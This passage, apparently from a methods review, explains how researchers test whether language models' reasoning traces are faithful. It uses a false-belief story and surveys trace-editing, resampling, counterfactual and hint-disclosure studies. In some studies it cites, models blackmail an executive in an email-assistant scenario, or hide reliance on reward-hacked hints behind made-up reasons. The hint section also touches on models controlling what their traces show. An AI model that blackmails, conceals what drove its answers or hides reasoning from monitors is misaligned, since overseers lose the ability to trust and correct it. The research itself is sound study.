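An edit may make a model less sure of "drawer" without making it answer "jar". Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure such changes with log-probabilities:

*s* = log *p*(answer | question, trace) − log *p*(answer | question, edited trace)

Both terms use the original answer, and the question includes the story. If the probability of "drawer" falls from 0.96 to 0.48, *s* is log 2, or about 0.69. In general, the edit makes the original answer *e*ˢ times less likely, and a negative score means the edit made the answer more likely.

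Swaroop and colleagues replaced each step of a trace with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject. They then scored the original answer in three ways. The table shows the average scores for Qwen3-8B before they trained it to rely more on its steps.

| What happens after the edited step | GSM8K (school mathematics) | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes new steps | 0.58 | 0.09 |
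| The old later steps stay | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Nothing: the step and all later ones are gone | 3.47 | 0.15 |

On GSM8K, with the same model and questions, the third score is eight times the second, so a score means little unless the researcher reports what happened to the rest of the trace.

A high score is not always good, either. Swaroop and colleagues found that traces scoring above 8 were typically incoherent, while in those scoring below 0.5 the model typically ignored or corrected the edit. The score also does not show where the lost probability went. For Mara's story, the investigator should check that it went to "jar" rather than to "shelf" or nonsense.

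A small effect can change sign depending on whether it is measured in probability or log-probability. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which compares traces in different languages, reports an estimate for truncated traces of 0.015 in probability but −0.08 in log-probability. Reporting both measures and the share of answers that switched avoids relying on one scale.

### Following, ignoring and correcting the edit

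If the model switches to "jar" much more often than after the control edit, its answer depends causally on what the trace contains about Mara's view. This doesn't show that the model reasons carefully. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs for a haiku, but planted a rule in its reasoning that such requests should get a sonnet. The model wrote fourteen lines, even after a warning that the user wanted a haiku and not a sonnet, and defended the result when challenged. A model that follows planted text this readily would probably also follow "Mara saw the move", even if the story plainly contradicted it.

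If the model still answers "drawer" after the edit, it may have taken the answer straight from the story, or the trace may contain the same information elsewhere. "Mara left" already implies that she missed the move, so changing only the next sentence leaves the reason for her false belief in place. The investigator should change every sentence that states or implies that fact before concluding that the answer does not depend on the trace.

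In the third outcome, the model writes something like "Wait, Mara had already left" and then answers "drawer". It has compared the edited statement with the story, rejected it and written a correct one, so Mara's absence is back in the trace before the answer. The answer may depend entirely on this corrected text, even though someone who only counted switched answers would conclude that the model had ignored the edit.

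An edit can also affect later reasoning when the model rejects it. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trace in which the model immediately dropped an inserted claim, but the edit still influenced its later reasoning, which contained a new error and ended in a false answer. To test whether the answer depends on a correction, the investigator can edit the correction as well, or make the model answer before writing one.

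When an answer doesn't follow an edit, it is hard to tell whether the model silently ignored the edit or corrected it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) had a language model sort such continuations, and it labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of them as ignoring the edit, depending on the wording of its instructions. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed every time on whether the edit had led the model into error. The share of answers that follow an edit is therefore much more reliable than the split between ignoring and correcting it.

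### The 2023 experiments

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests that researchers still use: cutting the trace short, adding a mistake and letting the model continue, rewording the beginning of the trace, and replacing the whole trace with dots. The researchers ran these tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions, none about beliefs. The model was not a reasoning model in today's sense, and its traces averaged four sentences.

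One question was about a population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the answer choices, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

The table shows how much the answers changed on five of the eight sets. Each score is an average over the places where the researchers cut or altered the trace, and 0 means the answer never changed.

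| Questions | Trace cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without a trace (%) | Accuracy with a trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The same model relied heavily on its trace for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. On logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only about one point but often changed the answer, so accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model relies on its trace. The mistake scores may be somewhat too high, because the model wrote the rest of the trace again and could have reached a different answer without any mistake.

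Rewording the trace barely affected accuracy, and replacing it with dots gave no improvement over having no trace. Lanham and colleagues took this as evidence that the benefit of traces comes neither from information hidden in the exact phrasing nor from the extra computation alone. On seven of the eight sets, writing a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, possibly because a more capable model needs the trace less.

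Later work has refined the cutting test. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports cutting traces at steps that came after the model had settled on an answer, according to readings of its internal state. These cuts preserved or improved the answer more often than cuts at a matched control step in the same trace.

### Edits that predict a particular answer

An edit can change the answer by confusing the model. In a stricter test, researchers specify the new answer in advance and count only switches to that answer, such as from "drawer" to "jar".

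Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, built puzzles about invented words to test this. The prompt lists facts of the form "The *r* of X is Y", and the model has to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each result. The researchers replaced one result with another word from the list, deleted the rest of the trace and let the model continue. The prompt also contained facts about the replacement word, so they knew which final answer should follow. Qwen3-4B gave that answer in 88.2% of 873 cases.

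Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane then made the same change inside the model using activation patching, which left the text alone and copied in the internal activity from a run where the step had the other result. The predicted answer appeared 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they copied the activity to a random place in the trace. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the model's own reasoning depends on its steps, perhaps because an edit makes the model reread a transcript that is no longer consistent. The gap between the two methods was widest on the easiest puzzles, at 20.2 points for two-step chains and 6.6 for six-step ones.

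Part of the gap is probably due to failures of the patching method. Patching the fact in the prompt itself should nearly always change the answer, but it did so only 83% of the time. The written steps still clearly mattered in these puzzles, where the model had to look up one invented word after another and could not rely on anything it had learned before.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, studied structures that a model fills in before answering, such as a marking rubric for a chemistry answer or a list of a program's variables after each line. In each case a fixed rule, *C*, computes the answer that a structure implies. They tested 12 models on four sets of tasks, with the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models off, and compared two scores:

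- *Before editing*: the share of items on which the model's answer *y* matched its own structure *m*, so that *y* = *C*(*m*).
- *Before and after editing*: the share on which that held and the new answer *y*\* also matched the edited structure *m*\*, so that *y*\* = *C*(*m*\*).

On three of the four sets, the second score was about 20 points lower on average. Many models gave answers that agreed with their own structures but didn't update those answers when the structures changed. Someone who only compared the original trace with the answer would have missed this.

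The program traces most closely resemble belief stories because they track values as events change them, just as a list of where Mara thinks the key is after each sentence does. On the program tasks, the score of the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 0.74 to 0.16. The model could apparently run the program from the code in the prompt and had little need for the edited list. On chemistry marking, where it needs the rubric to work out the mark, its score fell only from 0.83 to 0.70.

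The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. The difference may be due more to the items than to the direction of the edit, since only items that a model had got wrong could be corrected, and those were probably harder.

An edit often contradicts the prompt, as "Mara saw the move" does if the story clearly places her in another building. A model is arguably right not to follow such an edit. Somov and colleagues told models that the structure might have been altered and should take priority. With the strongest wording, Qwen3-8B's second score rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on chemistry marking but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking. Such an instruction also changes what the test measures, from how the model normally treats its own reasoning to whether it obeys the edited text.

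### Harder questions, stronger effects

Jia and Mu tested whether a model relies more on its trace when the task is harder. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, introduced an error into one step, deleted what followed and had the model continue from there. Each cell below gives the model's original accuracy on the questions, then the share of edits that led to a wrong answer.

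| Model | GSM8K | MMLU (exam questions) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5%, 3.9% | 74.8%, 22.3% | 57.9%, 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3%, 12.4% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 40.1%, 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 38.5%, 5.1% | 52.4%, 2.7% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors in the trace carried through to the answer more often on the harder sets. The type of edit does not explain this difference. When a number was changed, the error reached Gemma's answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K but 64.5% of the time on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Among exam subjects, which all used the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

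None of the seven kinds of edit was a harmless rewording, and almost any change might cause a mistake on a hard question. Words from the edit did reappear more often in the continuations that went wrong, which suggests that the models were using the planted error, but a rewording control would show how much of the effect this explains. The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. In a random sample, human judges found that edits had misled Gemma on 24% of those items, compared with 44% according to the original labels. That is still higher than the 15% for exam questions.

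The DeepSeek model is the only one of the three with reasoning training, and edits seldom misled it. Jia and Mu suggest that such training encourages a habit of checking. But they edited the steps that the model writes after its thinking passage, so if the thinking stayed in the context, the model still had an intact copy of the reasoning. Fu and colleagues' test of the full DeepSeek-R1 had the same weakness, because it randomised the thinking but left the later steps intact.

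Mara's story is very easy for a current model. Even if editing the trace for this story has no effect, the same model may rely on its trace for a story with six characters and a dozen moves. The editing test is therefore most informative on stories that the model usually gets right with a trace and usually gets wrong without one.

### When the last line decides the answer

Traces usually end by stating the answer, which can make an editing test misleading. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, demonstrates this with worked solutions to GSM8K problems, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, by 76 points, while corrupting the first or middle third did no harm. When Garcia removed only the answer line and kept all the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered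 accuracy by just 4 points, which suggests that most of the original drop came from changing the stated answer.

Garcia then kept every step correct and changed only the final line to a wrong answer. On 500 problems, the model's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.28, and it gave the planted wrong answer 63% of the time. Its accuracy with the question alone was 0.06, so it needed the steps to solve most of the problems.

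In a separate comparison on 300 problems, the model mostly copied the last line of the trace. Its accuracy was 0.95 when wrong steps were followed by the right final line, and 0.40 when right steps were followed by a wrong one.

The same model still seems to have worked out the answer as it wrote its own solutions. When Garcia stopped it partway through and asked for an answer, it was right 2% of the time after one step and 27% after three, compared with 56% after the whole solution. But when it later read a finished solution, it relied on the stated result. Even when it had written the solution itself, it followed a wrong last line 69% of the time.

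Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a heading before the question. The effect also shrinks with model size. Under the same wording, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong last line 6% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 1%. The strongest current models may hardly show the effect, but checking takes little effort. Most of these results come from arithmetic, though on 150 commonsense questions with answers in words, the rate of following the wrong answer was 76%.

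Lanham and colleagues had already noticed part of the problem, so they reworded only the beginning of each trace. Rewording all of it would have kept the stated answer and trivially produced the same result.

For perspective-taking, the rule is to remove the stated conclusion before testing the reasoning. The table shows why by listing the answer a model would give to Mara's original story if it relied on the statement about what she saw, the stated conclusion, or the story itself.

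| Trace contains | Relies on what Mara saw | Relies on the conclusion | Relies on the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did not see", no conclusion | drawer | nothing to copy | drawer |
| "Saw", no conclusion | jar | nothing to copy | drawer |
| "Saw", then "she will look in the drawer" | jar | drawer | drawer |
| "Did not see", then "she will look in the jar" | drawer | jar | drawer |

If the investigator edits "did not see" but leaves the conclusion, as in the third row, the model could answer "drawer" because it copied the last line or because it went back to the story. The second row removes that ambiguity, and the fourth separately tests how strongly the conclusion influences the answer.

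As the traces of Lu and colleagues showed, removing the last sentence may not be enough, because an earlier step such as "Mara thinks the key is in the drawer" also contains the answer. The investigator should delete every sentence that attributes a location to Mara's belief and keep only the sentences about what she did, saw or heard. The investigator should then measure baseline accuracy with the shortened trace before corrupting any steps, because removing the answer can itself lower accuracy. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a neutral sentence, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-7B fell from 0.61 to 0.27 before any steps were corrupted.

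Garcia recommends that any study of this kind compare accuracy with and without the trace, record where the trace states the answer, and test edits at the beginning, middle and end. All three checks apply to belief stories without change.

### Text that the model would not have written

A common objection to editing is that the model is unlikely to have written the new text itself. For example, a capable model would almost never write "Mara saw the move" after "Mara left". If the model ignores the inserted sentence, it may be treating the sentence as a slip, and if it follows the sentence, it may be doing something it never does with its own reasoning.

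Models do not seem to recognise that someone has tampered with their traces. Napa and colleagues altered half of the traces that four open reasoning models produced on mathematics, science and general exam questions. The models did no better than chance at telling whether a trace had been altered, and only modestly better when warned that it might have been. When told that one step had changed, they rarely found a reworded or missing step, but they located an irrelevant insertion between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time.

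That answers only part of the objection, because a model can treat inserted text differently without reporting that anything is wrong. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to identify inserted text from changes in its behaviour, and warns that a model may refuse to continue because of the content alone. Likewise, "Wait, Mara had already left" shows that a model found a contradiction with the story, but not that it suspected an edit.

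Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, propose resampling instead. They stop the trace just before a chosen sentence, have the model write many alternatives, and keep the ones with the meaning they want. The model then continues from each of these. This way, the replacement is something the model could have written at that point.

They compared the two methods on scenarios in which a model, acting as a company's email assistant, might blackmail an executive or expose private information. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other traces had almost no effect on the final decision. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated the bad behaviour. The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no effect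 on the text around them, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones, but about two thirds of both kinds shifted the model's plan. Sentences from outside the trace therefore often affected the reasoning, but the model seems to have returned to its original plan afterwards.

For a question with two answers, the effect of a sentence is easy to express:

effect = *p*(drawer | trace up to and including the sentence) − *p*(drawer | trace up to the sentence before)

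The investigator estimates each probability by letting the model finish the trace many times from that point. Macar and colleagues used 100 continuations per sentence in the blackmail scenario. They also applied a measure like the one above to a model screening job applicants. When a trace contained a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence had a very small effect because the earlier text had already made that decision likely. "So she will look in the drawer" would probably behave the same way. This is compatible with Garcia's results, because a conclusion that follows naturally from the reasoning may add almost nothing, while a different conclusion inserted by someone else may override the reasoning.

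Resampling also rules out an earlier misreading of the story as the cause of different answers. The runs share the same story and the same text up to the branch, so only the random choice of the next words differs. If runs that continue with "Mara saw the move" end in "jar" more often, the difference comes from the text written after the branch. Part of that difference could still come from other features of the chosen sentences, such as a more hesitant tone.

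A model may restore an idea after it is removed from the trace. Macar and colleagues therefore removed a sentence again whenever the same idea reappeared, and counted how many attempts it took. In the blackmail scenario, remarks about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them completely hardly changed the outcome. Statements of a plan were harder to remove, and removing them for good had larger effects. A test that removed each sentence only once showed little difference between the two. If a model keeps restoring "Mara did not see the move", the investigator should therefore keep removing it until it stops reappearing, then check whether the answer changes.

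In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of restoration differently. They adjust the model's weights to make it less likely to produce a particular step, then measure its confidence in an answer without letting it write any more reasoning. They tested this on mathematical problems. The method requires a separate adjustment for every step, and each adjustment might affect more than that step, although accuracy on unrelated questions was similar whether they suppressed important or unimportant steps.

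Resampling also has a practical limit in belief stories. When a story makes Mara's absence obvious, a good model may write a thousand alternatives without once writing that she saw the move. A slightly ambiguous story would help. If Mara is standing in the doorway with her back half turned when Tom moves the key, the model should write in some traces that she notices and in others that she doesn't. Both versions fit the story, so the investigator can compare sentences the model wrote itself. Such stories can't be used to measure accuracy, because they have no single right answer.

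### Editing beliefs instead of sentences

The closest evidence from belief tasks comes from a model that does not reason in free text. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that observes part of an agent's route and keeps separate records of the agent's desires and beliefs. The researchers edited one of these records halfway through the route and checked which goal the system then predicted. They compared this prediction with a simulated agent given the same edited state of mind.

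The edits shifted the predictions in the right direction, making the newly predicted goal more likely in every condition. Editing desires worked better than editing beliefs. When false beliefs were rare, changing the record so that the agent no longer believed a goal was open did not reliably make the system stop predicting that goal.

The result shows that the logic of the test works for beliefs, since an investigator can change what a system records about someone's mind and predict how its answer should change. But this system has a dedicated place for beliefs, and its designers know where it is. A language model writing about Mara can draw on the whole story and may never use the sentence about what she saw. Its answers might follow the edits often, as in the lookup puzzles, or rarely, as on easy arithmetic. To find out, an investigator has to run the edits on belief stories, starting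 with ones hard enough that the model needs to write something down.

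## Changing facts and cues to see whether the trace reports what mattered

Editing a trace shows whether the answer depends on the trace's text. To test whether the trace gives the right reasons, an investigator can change the story instead. If the answer changes when Mara stays in the room, her absence mattered, and a faithful trace should give it as a reason. If the answer stays the same when Tom forgets to water the plant, the trace should not give the plant as a reason. The model writes a new trace for each version of the story, so this test needs no access to the weights.

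### Measuring effect and credit

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) turned this comparison into a method. They treat a question as a set of concepts, which are pieces of information that could have had other values, such as the ages of two job candidates. A helper model lists the concepts, suggests other values for each, and rewrites the question with one concept replaced or removed and everything else the same.

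Each concept *C* then gets two scores. The first is its causal effect, which is how far the model's answers move when the concept changes. If *P* is the distribution of answers to the original question and *Q* the distribution for an altered one, the distance between them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

*D*(*Q* ‖ *P*) = Σ *Q*(*y*) ln [*Q*(*y*) / *P*(*y*)]

The sum runs over the possible answers *y*, and the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if the two distributions match. The causal effect of *C* is the average divergence over all the altered values.

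The second score, the explanation-implied effect, is the share of explanations that name the concept as an influence on the answer, averaged over the original question and its altered versions. Faithfulness on a question is the Pearson correlation between the two scores across the question's concepts. It is high when the explanations name as influences the concepts that have large effects on the answer and do not name the others.

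### Mara's story in numbers

Suppose that a model, run many times on Mara's story, answers "drawer" with probability 0.9 and "jar" with probability 0.1. When F2 changes so that Mara stays in the room, the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.7. The effect of F2 is

0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.1) = −0.33 + 1.36 = 1.03 nats

The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping them would give 0.79. The table adds invented figures for F3 and F4. Its last column gives the total variation distance, which Luo and colleagues use instead. With two possible answers, this distance is the size of the change in the probability of either one.

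| Fact changed | Drawer | Jar | Divergence (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | | |
| F2: Mara stays | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| F3: Tom leaves the key alone | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| F4: Tom does not water the plant | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The second measure is useful for F1. If Mara puts the key on a shelf, the model may answer "shelf" with probability 0.9 even though it never gave that answer to the original story. The divergence is then infinite because its formula divides by zero, but the total variation is 0.9. Matton and colleagues avoid exact zeros by estimating the probabilities with a regression instead of using raw counts.

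Small effects are hard to tell from noise. Matton and colleagues collected 50 runs of each version. With that many runs, two batches from the same unaltered story would differ by about 0.02 nats on average, which is at least as large as the effect of F3 in the table. Comparing two batches of the original story measures this noise for each model. Matton and colleagues reduce the noise by pooling information across questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

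Now compare three traces that this model might write:

- **Sound and complete:** "Mara put the key in the drawer and was away when Tom moved it, so she will look in the drawer." This credits F1 and F2, the two facts with large effects.
- **Unsound:** "Mara put the key in the drawer and left. Tom was too busy with the plant to tell her about the move, so she will look in the drawer." This also credits F4, which has no detectable effect.
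- **Incomplete:** "Mara put the key in the drawer, and people look for things where they left them." This credits only F1 and leaves out Mara's absence.

If the model credited the same facts on every run, the correlation between credit and total variation across F1 to F4 would be 0.96 for the first kind of trace, 0.52 for the second and 0.78 for the third. The incomplete trace scores higher than the unsound one, although it omits the fact that makes this a false-belief story. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that credited F1 and F2 in only 5% of its traces and never credited F3 or F4 would still score 0.96. An investigator should therefore report the effect and credit for each fact, and treat the correlation as a rough guide.

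### A fact that the trace rightly excludes

F3 needs more care than the others, because a good trace mentions it only to rule it out. If the model filters the facts, changing F3 should not change the answer "drawer". A judge that treats every mention of a fact as a claim that it influenced the answer would wrongly call such a trace unsound. The judge needs an instruction like the one Luo and colleagues wrote for hints, under which arguing against a suggestion does not count as relying on it.

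If changing F3 changes the answer, the model may not be applying the filter. For example, a model that always names the container without the key will answer "jar" when the story is changed so that Tom leaves the key in the drawer. Its trace may still mention what Mara knows, but its answer depends on where the key really is.

An unchanged answer is weaker evidence, because a model that always names the first container also gives it. The investigator can distinguish that model from one that filters facts by changing F3 again in the version where Mara stays. The table shows the probability of "drawer" for a model that filters reasonably well.

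| | Tom moves the key | Tom leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mara leaves | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Mara stays | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Tom's move shifts the answer by 5 points when Mara is away and by 65 when she is there. Fact filtering should produce this difference, because the same event should affect the answer only when the character could know about it. The model that always names the first container would show no shift in either row, while a model that ignores what Mara can know and names the key's real location would show a large shift in both.

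Matton and colleagues change one concept at a time. They acknowledge that this sometimes fails when concepts are related, and suggest changing several together. They also assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, which is a problem here because Mara cannot return to the room in F5 if she stays in it. The version in which she watches the move and then leaves avoids this problem, because she can still return.

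### What the method found

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions from a social bias test and 30 from medical licensing exams. They prompted the models to reason step by step before answering, but none was a reasoning model, and all are now old. The table gives the faithfulness scores with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
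| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little, so the individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. One asks for help with the measurements and the other checks the oven. The model has to say who is generally incompetent or that it can't be determined. In its explanations, GPT-4o always gave what the men were doing as a reason for its answer and never gave their wealth, although their actions had an effect of 0.03 and their wealth had an effect of 0.64.

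All three models almost always chose "undetermined" for this question. The two GPT models' explanations attributed this to the situation's ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both models often picked the man asking for help, even though the situation was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models decline to choose when a question mentions a social group. If so, the explanations left out a precaution that influenced the answers, though the precaution itself may have been sensible.

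A medical question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice and later refuses food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never credited it in its explanations. It nearly always credited her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10) instead. A doctor who read any one of these explanations without seeing the altered versions of the question would probably have found it reasonable.

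GPT-4o rewrote the questions and sometimes made errors. An investigator can write the altered versions of a five-sentence story by hand instead.

### Deleting what the explanation does not credit

Luo and colleagues use the same comparison to change the answer instead of grading the explanation. Their method, the removal wrapper, works as follows:

1. A helper model lists the concepts in the question.
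2. The main model answers and explains, and the helper marks which concepts the explanation credits.
3. The helper deletes all the other concepts from the question.
4. The main model answers the shortened question in a new conversation. This answer and its explanation replace the first ones.

A concept that the first explanation did not credit can't influence the second answer, because it has been removed. The final explanation is therefore complete, as long as the helper makes no mistakes and the second explanation credits the same concepts as the first.

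The researchers first tried this on multiple-choice questions with an added casual hint, such as a user's remark about liking one of the options. The table compares the unaided model, the model told to ignore the user's opinion, and the wrapper. "Hint credited" covers answers that the hint changed.

| Measure | Model | Unaided | Told to ignore opinions | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint credited | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.225 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
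| Hint credited | Gemma-4-12B | 0.120 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Effect-credit correlation | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| Effect-credit correlation | Gemma-4-12B | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 |

The perfect scores for credited hints follow from the design, because the wrapper deletes every hint that the explanation doesn't credit. The correlations are a fairer test, although the researchers measured them on questions where the hint was known to change the answer.

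On the social bias questions, which contain no planted hint, the gains were smaller and the intervals overlapped. The correlation rose from 0.622 to 0.819 for Gemma-4-12B, from 0.733 to 0.803 for Qwen3.5-27B, and hardly at all for Qwen3.5-9B. The wrapper cut the number of hidden concepts from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B but did not reduce it for Qwen3.5-9B, which credited different concepts each time it answered the same question.

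The wrapper repairs an explanation without showing whether the first one was faithful. Because the incomplete trace above cites only F1, the wrapper would cut the story down to "Mara puts the key in the drawer". The model would answer "drawer" again, and its explanation would now be complete. Mara's absence had a large effect on the original answer, but the deletion hides this because it also removes Tom's move, without which her absence makes no difference. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the first trace was complete, while a changed answer is stronger evidence that it left something out, provided the shortened story still makes sense.

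### Hints that a trace ought to mention

An investigator can add one irrelevant cue to a prompt instead of measuring every fact in the question. If the cue influences the model's answer, the trace should mention it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They added cues such as giving the right answer the same letter in every worked example, or attributing an answer to an authority. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

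Yanda Chen and colleagues on Anthropic's alignment team applied the test to two reasoning models in 2025. Anthropic compares it to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and checking whether the student mentions the note. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or invented metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message containing the answer and a claim that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system.

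Nobody can watch a model use a hint, so the researchers inferred it from the answers. They asked each question with and without the hint and kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option. Some of those switches would have happened anyway, so the score includes a correction for chance. As Luo and colleagues present it, the score is

(1 / α) × (switches whose trace mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted option)

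with a ceiling of 1. Here α is smaller the more switches chance can explain. If the model switched on 100 questions, mentioned the hint on 20 of them, and α is 0.8, the score is 0.20 / 0.8, or 25%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, averaged across hint types. For the group of prompts that included the one about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% and 19%. Traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Traces also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

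The researchers then trained a version of Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting more disclosure from a model that needed its trace more. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings their traces disclosed this less than 2% of the time. The traces often contained made-up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

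Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived and that the questions may have been too easy to require a trace. The hint might be harder to leave out on a task that forces a model to reason in writing.

### Why the disclosure rates vary

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 exam questions and the same six categories of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters explained little of the difference. Disclosure also varied greatly with the type of hint.

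| Hint | What the prompt contains | Disclosure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model chose this option before | 35.5 |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9 |
| Metadata | Tags that contain an answer key | 69.9 |
| Grader hacking | The answer that the automatic grader expects | 77.7 |
| Unethical information | An answer taken from a database without permission | 79.4 |
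| Visual pattern | Options reordered to put the hinted one first | Not scored |

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the judge used a broader definition of disclosure. The choice of judge does affect the result. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a language model found disclosure in 53.9% of cases, while a method that began by searching for phrases such as "professor said" found it in 97.3%. The methods differ on whether a trace counts as disclosing the hint if it mentions the professor but then presents its conclusion as the result of independent reasoning.

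The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on whether the judge reads the trace or the final reply. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in 87.5% of the traces but in only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a final reply is shorter and may just leave out most of the reasoning. In both cases, someone who reads only the reply will miss most of the disclosures, and a provider's summary could omit them too.

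A low score can therefore come from subtle hints or a strict judge as well as from the model. The unaided models that Luo and colleagues tested in 2026 disclosed 22.5% and 12.0% of hints, far less than most of the models Young tested. Luo's hints were passing remarks, and the judge counted a hint as disclosed only if the explanation used it as a reason. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the position of the cue also has an effect, and notes that earlier studies usually put the cue in the user's message.

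There is less public evidence on the strongest current models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what the leading developers had published up to October 2026. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggested that the model's traces were less faithful in some scenarios than those of an earlier model. Anthropic still reported unfaithful thinking, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind did not systematically report faithfulness tests. The developers measure faithfulness differently, so their figures can't be compared with each other or with the 25% and 39% from 2025.

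Davies and Bearman also report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its trace. This ability does not make a trace unfaithful, but it matters for hint tests. A model that lacks it can hardly hide a cue on purpose, but when a model has it, investigators can no longer assume that an omission was unintended.

### Reversed questions

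Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without planting a cue, by asking each question and its reverse. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in about 13% of pairs and DeepSeek-R1 in well under 1%. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In the published trace, it correctly reasoned from the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered No in 126 of 200 attempts. In the trace for this question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each trace looks acceptable alone, but together they show that something other than the stated argument affected the answer.

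The strict criteria required that accuracy on the two versions differ by at least 50 percentage points, that the model lean towards Yes or No across a whole group of similar questions, and that the version it got wrong be the one that went against this leaning. Ambiguous questions can look like bias, and earlier versions of the study, which filtered them less strictly, had reported rates between 3.2% and 19.6%. A larger thinking budget slightly raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, because the model made up reasons to answer some questions that it had declined for lack of information with a smaller budget.

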